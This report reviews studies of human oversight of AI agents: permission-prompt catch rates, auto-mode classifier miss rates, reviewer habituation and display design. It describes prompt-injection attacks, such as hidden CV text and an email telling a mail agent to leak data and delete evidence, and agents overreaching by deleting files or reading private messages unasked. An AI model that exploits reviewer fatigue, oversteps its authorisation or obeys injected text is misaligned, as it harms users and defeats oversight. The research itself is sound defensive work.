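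Most interruptions seem to have little to do with danger. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for interruptions in a sample of 500,000, the most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five leading categories is specifically about stopping a dangerous action, though some of the corrections may have prevented harm. Wu and colleagues found a similar order among developers, who most often reported stepping in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) and less often because it was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%).

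*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides independent records of almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public software projects. The developers had opted in to a tool that logs their conversations with agents, so the sample leans toward early adopters who work on public projects. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, and the figures on interruptions use only those sessions.

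Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. After about 46% of prompts, the user's next message corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something had failed. Interruptions and these later objections together followed 50.2% of prompts. A language model labelled the later objections, after the researchers had tested it against labels from human experts. The rates hardly varied with how much of the code the agent wrote, even when it wrote virtually all of it.

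People object after the agent has finished its turn about ten times as often as they interrupt it. That works well enough for a faulty function, which the agent can rewrite, but it is too late to save the year of interviews. Interrupting in time would take quick reactions, because the median turn in these sessions lasted about 20 seconds and a deletion can finish in a fraction of a second.

Baumann and colleagues also found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic, however, had reported that the agent asked more often than users interrupted, and that the gap widened on complex tasks. The two studies had different users and may also have counted questions differently. The discrepancy matters because a question from the agent is almost the only chance a user in bypass mode has to refuse an action before it happens.

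The share of people who interrupt agents is much larger than the share of turns that are interrupted. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect agents while they work, and 57% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they watch the output and intervene when needed. Someone who stops the agent once in 20 turns would truthfully say yes to either question, so neither percentage is the probability that someone is watching when the agent does something dangerous.

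People also combine approaches. Salerno and colleagues found that 52.3% check the result at the end, 50.5% set limits in advance, and 40.2% let the agent run with little active monitoring. Most pay more attention when the work is important or risky, but one interviewee described abandoning review almost entirely when three hours remained before a deadline.

An earlier interview study, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), found even less live supervision. The researchers interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Some developers put a lot of work into instructions and lists of forbidden actions before the agent started, and many planned the task with it, but they rarely watched it run. Most of the checking they described came afterwards. The researchers think this was partly because the developers gave agents small tasks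 that finished quickly, so the finding may not apply to agents that work for hours. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe developers who checked the agent's work by treating its plan as a reliable account of what it had done, taking passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimming a summary for anything odd. These shortcuts can be sensible for judging code, but they would do little to reveal an action outside it. If an agent deleted `raw-recordings` while finishing a programming task, every test could still pass, and the plan would include the deletion only if the agent had intended it from the start.

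### The change of default in August 2026

Most of this evidence describes people whose default was manual prompts. Anthropic announced that, from 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. People who had already chosen another default might see a one-time offer to switch, and a default that a user or administrator had pinned would not change. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through the API or a cloud provider still had to opt in, although Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month. On 22 October, it said that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week, and that Enterprise administrators would get an email before their default changed.

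Anthropic justified the change partly with its planted-command experiment, in which the classifier stopped many more of the dangerous commands than people did. Willison accepts that constantly asking people to confirm actions doesn't make them safe, but notes that the classifier let 11% of those commands through.

Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and they came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The agent took a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, and that was at least as serious as damaging a live production system, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions.

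This is useful evidence that serious overreach gets past manual approval in real work. The size of the difference is harder to interpret, because users chose their own approval setting and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. The percentages don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use, because they cover only flagged sessions, which are presumably much riskier than average. They also aren't miss rates, because the comparison leaves out the dangerous actions that a reviewer stopped.

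The new default also changes what the settings data mean. Auto mode ignores allow-rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as the one for Python, but keeps narrower ones. A developer who had allowed all shell commands therefore regains review when switching to auto mode and loses it when returning to manual prompts, where the old rules still apply. The 49.5% of users with a hand-made rule in June can't be assumed to be the share whose commands now escape review.

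Approval rates from before and after the change will also be hard to compare. Where auto mode is the default, many of the people who still answer prompts by hand will have chosen to, and they may read more carefully than the users who produced the 97% figure.

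## How many unsafe actions people approve: the experiments

In most experiments on human approval, researchers plant unsafe actions among an agent's requests and count how many of these actions participants refuse. With ordinary approval requests, the share refused has ranged from about 14% to about 60%.

### A dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic's planted-command experiment was the largest and produced the lowest figure. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and answered permission prompts. They knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not which behaviour it was measuring.

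Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. The other 86.4% approved, the figure used in the earlier example of an agent that asks before acting. With a sample this large, chance would move the result by only about two percentage points either way.

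Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and missed only six of the commands that people caught. This is a large difference, but the classifier's catch rate varies between tests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure from Anthropic that the classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions in production traffic. Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier's miss rate on those fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Its miss rate on the planted commands was 11%, between the other two results. All three results depend on which actions the testers or attackers present to the classifier.

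Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The overall 13.6% is therefore an average that depends on when the vendor made the swaps. It would presumably have been closer to 5% if every swap had come late in a long session.

The decline in the catch rate has only a modest effect on an estimate of harm, because about 83 in every 100 dangerous commands already get through at the start of the session. The catch rate then falls by more than two-thirds, but the number that get through rises only to about 95, an increase of roughly 14%.

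Anthropic doesn't report how often the same testers refused harmless commands, so the nearest comparison is with real Claude Code users, who refuse about 3% of all permission prompts. Testers refused dangerous commands at between four and five times that rate, so they were apparently paying some attention. After 50 prompts, their refusal rate was 5%, close to what one would expect from people who refuse occasionally without regard to danger. The comparison is loose because the testers and the users are different people doing different work.

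Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so we can't tell how the misses are spread across people. One tester in seven may read every prompt while the rest read none, or everyone may read about one prompt in seven. The difference matters once a user meets more than one dangerous prompt. If the same people are always careful, about 86% of users would approve all five of five dangerous prompts. If everyone's carefulness varies at random from prompt to prompt, about 48% would. The expected number of approvals is the same in both cases, but in the first, the harm falls repeatedly on the same people.

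It is also not entirely clear whether the testers were developers. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in the text but "paid developers" in the chart caption that Willison quotes. A software tester may read a shell command differently from a developer who writes such commands all day.

### Requests outside the assigned task

A developer has to work out what a command would do, but a general-purpose assistant can describe its actions in ordinary language, which people without technical training may find easier to judge. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested requests worded this way on US adults outside the software industry. They came from UserTesting, an online research service, and received $10 for a session of about 11 minutes. After exclusions, 113 participants remained.

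All participants supervised the same scripted assistant through one simulated day. The assistant sorted the inbox and calendar in the morning, got the user to the airport in the afternoon and finished the trip plans in the evening. The script contained 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the user had set, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass that nobody had requested. Each request described the action in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved. The assistant had no access to real accounts, and nobody could lose real money.

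Yan divided the participants among three approval settings. In the first, 34 people allowed or denied every action. In the second, a model had screened the actions, and 44 people decided only on those it passed to them. In the third, 35 people wrote their own standing rules before the day began.

People asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, and those with model-assisted review blocked 53.9%. In the model-assisted group, the model let eight actions run and passed the other ten to participants. Those ten included all seven overreach actions, so participants decided on all of the overreach themselves.

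These participants refused no larger a share of the overreach, even though they answered ten requests instead of 18 and the model had already removed much of the routine work. The share they refused was 5.7 percentage points smaller, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of this size.

A catch rate means little without a count of the good actions that people refused, because someone who refuses every action catches every unsafe one. Yan reports both, and the results make it clear that participants were reading the requests. When they had to approve every action, 94.1% of the required actions went ahead, so they refused only about 6% of what they needed, compared with about 60% of what they had not asked for. With model-assisted review, 96.9% of the required actions went ahead.

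The 59.6% figure is less precise than the one from the coding study. It comes from 238 decisions by 34 people. If the decisions were independent, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, but it is probably wider because each person made seven decisions.

Approval rates also varied widely between actions. The table shows the share of requests that participants approved. The last column includes only participants whose own rules required the assistant to ask them.

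| Overreach action | Approved every action | Model-assisted review | Own rules, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
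| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |

Almost everyone approved the call to the airport. It counts as overreach because the user had not asked for it, but many people would be glad of it, so approving it is hard to describe as a mistake. Leaving out this one action raises the catch rate for people who were asked to approve every action from 59.6% to 67.6%. The measured catch rate therefore depends on which actions a researcher plants. It would have been almost zero with seven calls of this kind and about 80% with seven public posts.

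The label "overreach" records whether the user authorised an action, not how much damage it does. An analyst estimating harm should therefore give more weight to rows such as the deletion and the private messages than to the airport call.

Approvals didn't follow the severity of the action very closely either. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 12 approved permanently deleting a timesheet, the same number that approved the $12 insurance. This result doesn't support assuming that people refuse irreversible actions far more often than trivial ones, but it is a weak test because it used a single scripted timesheet that belonged to nobody.

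### Why people's own rules protected them less

Standing rules are an attractive alternative to constant approval because users can decide what they want while they are calm and let the software enforce it. In Yan's third group, each participant set one rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Each rule let the assistant act automatically, required it to ask first, or prohibited the action.

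These participants blocked 39.6% of the overreach. After adjustment for differences between actions and the order in which they appeared, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people whose approval was needed for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than under model-assisted review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

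The rules had little effect because most of them left the decision to the user. Of the 140 rules that participants wrote, 114 were "ask" rules, 16 were "never" rules and 10 were "allow" rules. Under an "ask" rule, the user has to decide when the action comes up, which is also what happens without a rule.

The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions between them, and the counts show where the protection was lost:

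| What the participant's rule said | Overreach actions | Blocked | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 31 | 31 | 0 |
| Allow | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Ask | 199 | 66 | 133 |
| Total | 245 | 97 | 148 |

Participants approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among people who were asked to approve every action. Nine in ten of the actions that went ahead did so because a person had just approved them.

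If participants with rules had refused about 60% of these 199 requests, as participants without rules did, they would have stopped 119. With the 31 actions that "never" rules blocked, the total would have been 150 of 245, or 61%. The rules would then have protected people about as well as asking for approval of every action, with fewer interruptions.

People with rules approved more of the requests for each of the seven actions. The groups didn't answer exactly the same requests, because a "never" rule removes some of the requests that its owner would have refused, but this can't explain the gap. Even if participants had refused all 15 actions that their "allow" rules let through, they would have blocked only 112 of the 245, or 46%. Yan's experiment wasn't designed to find out why people with rules approved more.

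The way Yan recruited participants could also have skewed the comparison. Yan first assigned people to groups at random, then recruited more for the rules group alone to bring it closer to the size of the others. Among the 94 participants from the original random assignment, the gap between rules and approval of every action was 25.0 percentage points, so the later recruits didn't create it.

Participants' clearest missed chance to block unsafe actions involved private information. Both actions in this category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them without blocking anything the user needed. Ten of the 35 participants chose "never" and 23 chose "ask". Those who chose "ask" made a reasonable choice, since they couldn't have known that the script contained no legitimate request for private data. But it protected them only if they then refused, and they approved about two-thirds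 of the time.

Some participants who approved an overreach request had said beforehand that they never wanted such an action. Before the simulated day, everyone answered eight questions about examples of what an assistant might do, and some of these examples closely matched actions in the script. In the rules group, participants received 56 overreach requests that matched an example to which they had answered "never", and they approved 24 of them. Asking people what they would refuse may therefore not reliably show how many unsafe actions they would miss. Some participants may also have changed their minds for good reasons when they saw the details, and the records don't show which approvals were mistakes and which were changes of mind.

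Participants who wrote rules answered 10.9 requests on average instead of 18. Including the time spent writing rules, they spent about 129 seconds on permissions, compared with 142 seconds for people who approved every action, but this difference could be due to chance. Participants reported feeling in control under all three settings, so their sense of control did not indicate how much overreach they had let through.

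In a real product, a "never" rule might also fail to block an action it should. The rules in the study worked perfectly because Yan decided in advance which rule applied to each scripted action. In a separate test, software chose the rule from each tool's name and description, and "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked.

### Overseeing a web agent on manipulative pages

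Reading an approval request carefully helps only if the request shows the danger. When an agent uses a website, the danger may be elsewhere on the page, in a pre-ticked box or a paragraph of terms that the agent never scrolls to. Designers call such features dark patterns when they steer people into choices they would not otherwise make.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each with one of 16 dark patterns. They asked 22 people to complete eight tasks alone and to oversee Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, on eight others. Participants watched recordings of Operator and could pause them where it would have asked for confirmation. Letting the recording play on counted as approval, and skipping ahead counted as disagreement. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about manipulation.

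The avoidance rate is the share of people who escaped the manipulation. Its simple average across the 16 designs was 72% for people working alone and 85% for people overseeing the agent. Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks. In the rates they report, however, avoidance was higher with oversight in ten tasks, the same in four and lower in two. About 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's choice moves a rate by roughly nine percentage points, and only the largest differences are worth taking seriously.

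The biggest improvement was for harmful default settings, such as a pre-selected box that shares the user's data. People working alone avoided these 33.3% of the time, compared with 80.0% with the agent. Trick questions showed a similar improvement, from 45.5% to 81.8%. People did worse with the agent on pages that made optional account registration look compulsory, at 25.0% compared with 40.0% alone, though this is a difference of only a person or two.

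An avoidance rate of 85% doesn't mean that people caught 85% of the agent's mistakes, because the agent often made none. In an earlier phase of the study, Tang and colleagues ran Operator on the same 16 tasks with nobody watching. It avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask for confirmation in the other five. If the recordings followed the same pattern, those five tasks depended most on the human decision:

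| Type of manipulation | Avoided, working alone | Avoided, overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Trick questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |

Across these five, people overseeing the agent avoided the manipulation 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% when they worked alone. The 54% approximates a catch rate better than the 85% does, though still only roughly.

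The comparison with people working alone is useful because a user's real alternative may be to do the job without an agent. The other experiments measure only how much a human reviewer adds to an agent. On these pages, the person and the agent together did better than the person alone. This result applies only to Operator, the most cautious of the six agents that Tang and colleagues tested. The four general-purpose models that they connected to a browser never stopped to ask, so a person overseeing one would have had to step in without being asked.

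Participants often avoided a manipulation without recognising it. They tended to stop the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. In 66% of the tasks they oversaw, participants said they had not noticed any manipulation, compared with 59% of those they did alone. An estimate of harm should count avoiding a manipulation unknowingly as a success, since the user's data stays private either way. But people who stop whenever the agent surprises them also abandon some tasks that were going well, and the avoidance rate doesn't account for those.

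### Noticing that an agent has been compromised

An agent can also work against its user because someone else has tampered with it. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice. They recruited 303 people through Prolific, an online research platform, and gave each person three of nine tasks to complete with an agent. Every task contained an attack. In one, hidden text in a CV led a recruitment agent to exaggerate the candidate's qualifications. In another, an email contained instructions for a mail agent to send personal information to the attacker and then delete the evidence.

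Participants didn't approve or deny individual actions as part of the measure. They finished the task and then answered whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's output. Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing, which is generous. They also varied the warnings that people saw:

| Warning | Noticed anything unusual |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
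| A reminder beside every response | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task | 25.0% |
| All participants | 14.1% |

Only 2.7% correctly described the attack, a figure that appears to come from the group with the single notice.

Li and colleagues describe three groups of 101, 103 and 99 people but report results for groups of 183, 60 and 60. The overall rate of 14.1% depends on the second set of sizes, in which most people saw the weakest warning. With equal groups, the same three rates would average about 18%. The rates for each warning are therefore more useful than the overall rate, although uncertainty about who was in each group affects them too.

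It is also unclear how much the percentages describe people and how much they describe tasks. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues count 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack, presumably in at least one of their three tasks.

These results show that people who are concentrating on a task rarely suspect the agent on their own. An approval process that relies on users to become suspicious without being shown a specific action would therefore miss most attacks of this kind. The catch rate could be lower than the rates reported here, because someone might notice that a recommendation looks odd and accept it anyway. It could also be higher, because someone might refuse to let an agent send an email without suspecting an attack, just as some of Tang and colleagues' participants avoided manipulations they hadn't seen.

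Other researchers have studied whether people notice faults in finished code, rather than which actions they approve. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a controlled study that uses silent failures in a coding agent's work to test whether people start checking on their own, and visible failures to test how their checking changes once the need for it is obvious. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks that weren't suited to finding them.

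### Catch rates side by side

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests under four displays. The 20 who saw a conventional prompt caught 45.0% of the unsafe requests.

| Study and setting | Reviewers | How much of what they saw was unsafe | What counted as a catch | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
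| Anthropic, coding prompts | 1,053 paid testers | One prompt per session | Refusing the command | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 requests | Refusing the action | 59.6% |
| Yan, model-assisted review | 44 people outside the software industry | 7 of 10 requests | Refusing the action | 53.9% |
| Yan, own rules | 35 people outside the software industry | About half of the requests | Refusing the action, or blocking it with a rule | 39.6% |
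| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 requests | Refusing the action | 45.0% |
| Tang and colleagues, overseeing a web agent | 22 people | Every page was manipulative | Escaping the manipulation by any route | 85% on average |
| Li and colleagues, compromised agent | 303 people | Every task contained an attack | Reporting afterwards that something seemed unusual | 8.6% to 25.0%, by warning |

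The average of these figures depends on an arbitrary choice of weights. Across just the coding study and Yan's condition requiring approval of every action, which both count refusals, the average catch rate is 37% if each study counts equally, 22% if each decision does and 15% if each person does. No group of participants in either study had a catch rate close to any of these averages.

The coding testers refused far less often than Yan's participants, even though Anthropic describes its planted commands as clearly dangerous and Yan's list includes a helpful phone call. The severity of the actions therefore can't explain the gap, but several other differences could. The coding testers read commands instead of plain descriptions, some had already answered more than 50 prompts, and each saw only one dangerous command among many routine ones. In Yan's study, more than a third of the requests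 were overreach, which repeatedly reminded participants that the assistant might do something they hadn't asked for. Because all of these conditions differed at once, the two results don't show how much each one contributed.

The coding study comes closest to matching how rare dangerous requests are in ordinary use. Its testers also did much the same thing as a developer who approves a long run of shell commands, so 13.6% is the better starting figure for a coding agent under manual review. Yan's results are more relevant to an assistant that makes a few requests a day in plain language, and the rate for the particular kind of action is preferable to the average. The rate of 8.6% to 25.0% from Li and colleagues is unsuitable as a catch rate for either product because it records what people noticed, not which actions they stopped.

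## What makes a reviewer more or less likely to catch an unsafe action

The same developer might refuse `rm -rf raw-recordings` as the first prompt of the morning and approve it as the sixtieth. A miss rate measured in an experiment depends on the conditions reviewers worked under, so an analyst who applies it elsewhere needs to know what those conditions were and how much the rate would change under others.

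### Repetition

People respond less and less to something that keeps appearing without consequences, which psychologists call habituation. A developer who keeps approving harmless commands may eventually click yes regardless of what the prompt contains. Approval fatigue includes both habituation and ordinary tiredness.

Researchers documented the problem long before AI agents existed. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) varied the wording and presentation of a consent dialog shown to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People were less likely to consent when the dialog asked politely or its button labels made the choice look voluntary, contrary to earlier findings in social psychology. Their explanation is that people had become used to dialogs that block their way until they agree, presumably because of software licence agreements, and accepted familiar-looking ones without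 thinking.

If that is right, habits carry over between products, and someone may already be habituated when they see an agent's first permission prompt. The experiment doesn't give a miss rate, though, because agreeing to a privacy tool's terms isn't necessarily a mistake.

Hossain and colleagues connect agent approvals to two other studies. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permission screens that appeared when they installed an app. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt found that the effectiveness of browser security warnings depended strongly on their design, which is a reason not to treat habituation as inevitable.

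More recent evidence comes from reviews of code written by agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers 11,429 reviews of pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) by 400 repeat reviewers. As reviewers gained experience with agents' pull requests, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, they requested changes less often, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code. Approval rates for pull requests written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

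This looks like habituation, but reviewers may instead have learned which jobs an agent does well and stopped giving it the others, in which case they were right to approve more. According to the paper, the median pull request didn't get smaller, but size is a poor measure of quality. The data show that reviewers commented less, but without labels for which changes were faulty, we can't tell whether they missed more.

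The planted-command experiment does measure misses, and testers' catch rate fell from about 17% to about 5% within a session. It can't show how much of the drop came from habit, tiredness or a reasonable expectation that the next command would be harmless too. The cause matters for improving the rate, because a redesigned prompt might interrupt a habit and a break might help with tiredness, but neither would change an accurate belief that danger is rare.

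Repetition can also reduce coverage, because people get rid of the prompts. Of 16 agent users screened for the study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. One click on the ordinary version of that button gave the agent unrestricted use of the tool, while the version the paper tests limits each approval to a specific boundary. An analyst who models fatigue only as a rising miss rate will underestimate harm, because some tired users stop seeing the prompts altogether.

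### Rare dangers and reliable agents

In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching for a target in images miss it more often when it rarely appears. One explanation is that someone who almost never finds anything learns to stop looking sooner.

The same reasoning applies to permission prompts. Suppose a reviewer starts with no idea how often prompts are dangerous, then sees $n$ harmless ones in a row. A standard rule of thumb, Laplace's rule of succession, gives this estimate for the next prompt:

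$$P(\text{dangerous}) = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

The estimated chance that the next prompt is harmful is 25% after two harmless prompts and about 2% after 50. It is sensible for a reviewer to read less carefully after 50 harmless prompts, but this leaves them poorly prepared for a harmful one.

The size of this effect for agent approvals is unknown. None of the experiments that produced the catch rates compared earlier varied only the share of unsafe requests. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, half the requests were unsafe. The researchers warn that professionals who rarely see a violation may behave differently, and they recommend that future studies vary the share.

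*Looks Fine to Me* provides the closest evidence. It reports the 36-person study cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. Each participant completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made the supplied checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, it contained a silent defect, which those checks did not detect. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants could read the code, edit it, run their own tests or question the agent.

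People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. They fixed 12 of the 24 that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of the 11 where one correct task came in between. A visible failure may have made people look harder, and a single correct task may have been enough to undo the effect.

The second group had only six people, and task difficulty varied widely, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, but they call it suggestive. Overall, participants caught almost the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%), so any increase in vigilance was brief.

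If the pattern holds for approvals, reviewers will catch a higher share of unsafe actions in an experiment that presents several obviously dangerous requests close together than they would in ordinary work. This may have happened in Yan's study.

People also tend to monitor a system less closely once it has proved reliable and they trust it. This is called automation complacency. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on complacency and bias in 2010 and explained both in terms of attention. A participant in the interviews that preceded the 36-person study said they examined the AI's work at first, then stopped once they knew it was doing a good job.

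Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who leave work to an agent become less able to notice its mistakes over time, because they get less practice at the skills needed to do so. The paper draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument, which she called an irony of automation, that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

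The position paper takes much of its evidence from other kinds of automation or from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. *Looks Fine to Me* offers little support for either view of whether experience with agentic tools helps or hurts, since participants with more of it were neither significantly better nor significantly worse at fixing silent defects. But a single session can't reveal a gradual loss of skill, and experienced users may have started out as better programmers, which could hide such a loss.

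Complacency can cancel part of the benefit of a safer agent, especially when reviewers were careful to begin with. Suppose an improved agent makes one dangerous request per thousand instead of two, but reviewers trust it more and their miss rate rises from 50% to 80%. They then approve 0.8 dangerous requests per thousand instead of 1.0, a reduction of 20% rather than the 50% they would have achieved with an unchanged miss rate. The coding testers' miss rate was already 86.4%, so it had less room to rise. Even if reviewers like them began missing every dangerous request, halving the number of those requests would still cut approvals of them by about 42%.

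### What the prompt shows

A careful reviewer can still approve a dangerous action if nothing on the prompt suggests danger. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in deployed products show a raw command on a single line. Products generally use more informative displays for other decisions, such as approving a file edit (shown as a before-and-after comparison) or a whole plan (shown as an outline).

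*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and lists uninformative approval prompts as a factor in 31. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Similarly, the prompt for `rm -rf raw-recordings` shows the folder's name but not that it holds the only copy of the interviews. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should make clear whether an action can be undone, which this user most needed to know.

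Hossain and colleagues tested how much additional information helps reviewers. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer would have to know how the agent made the file to see that sending it breaks the user's rule.

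Reviewers made 240 of the study's 960 decisions with each of the four displays. The first, a plain prompt, briefly described the action. The second added the exact details the agent would pass to the tool. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but gathered the relevant ones into a statement of what the action would do, linked to the events behind it.

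| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| Linked summary of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the plain prompt. The margin of error on that difference is probably at least 12 points, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

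The evidence for the linked summary is weaker. After adjustment for differences between scenarios and participants, it reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 points compared with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, which includes no effect. The evidence that the summary saved time, about five seconds per decision, is slightly better, though the interval only just excludes zero.

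The summary made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. Participants approved seven of 30 such requests with the summary and the same number without it. A single sentence may be too short to explain how sensitive data passed through several files before reaching the one in the request.

A summary's accuracy also depends on the software that writes it. In a separate test without human reviewers, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software detected 107 of 120 violations, or 89.2%. The statements in the user study were correct, so the 24.2% figure doesn't include the effect of a missing or misleading one. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing deliberately wrong summaries, since people might trust a confident statement more than their own reading of a log.

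Showing reviewers more information takes more of their time and leads them to refuse more harmless requests, which is easy to overlook when half the requests are unsafe. Suppose only one request in a thousand is unsafe and the rates in the table stay the same. Replacing the plain prompt with the linked summary would then prevent one unsafe approval in about every 3,200 requests. At 17 extra seconds each, those requests would take about 15 more hours to review, and users would refuse about 190 more harmless ones. That might be worthwhile to save a year of interviews, but not to avoid a $12 insurance purchase. It would make more sense to reserve the detailed display for actions that are hard to undo, especially since people are unlikely to keep spending half a minute on every routine command.

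The layout of the choices also affects which one people pick. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, randomly varied the cookie banners people saw on websites. Without any manipulative design, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. Putting some options behind extra clicks strongly shifted choices toward those that were easier to reach. A permission prompt that makes refusing harder than approving would presumably also raise the miss rate, even if it described the action perfectly.

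### Checking without finding the problem

Some reviewers check the agent's work but look in the wrong place. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines this in three studies using Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and displays a running record of its steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

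In the first study, one task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it instead. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. The record contained the agent's steps, but participants found it long and repetitive.

For the final study, the researchers built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps. Each participant judged eight finished tasks, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

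With the new display, accuracy rose only slightly, from 72.9% to 77.1%. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 before. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

The catch rate, calculated from the reported averages, was 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the original display. An analyst who saw only the overall accuracy might wrongly conclude that the new display helped people catch more errors.

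With 12 people, the other differences are uncertain too. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved finding errors includes zero, and the interval for the increase in participants' confidence barely excludes it. The researchers didn't test whether higher confidence leads to worse decisions later, but a person who feels sure has less reason to check again.

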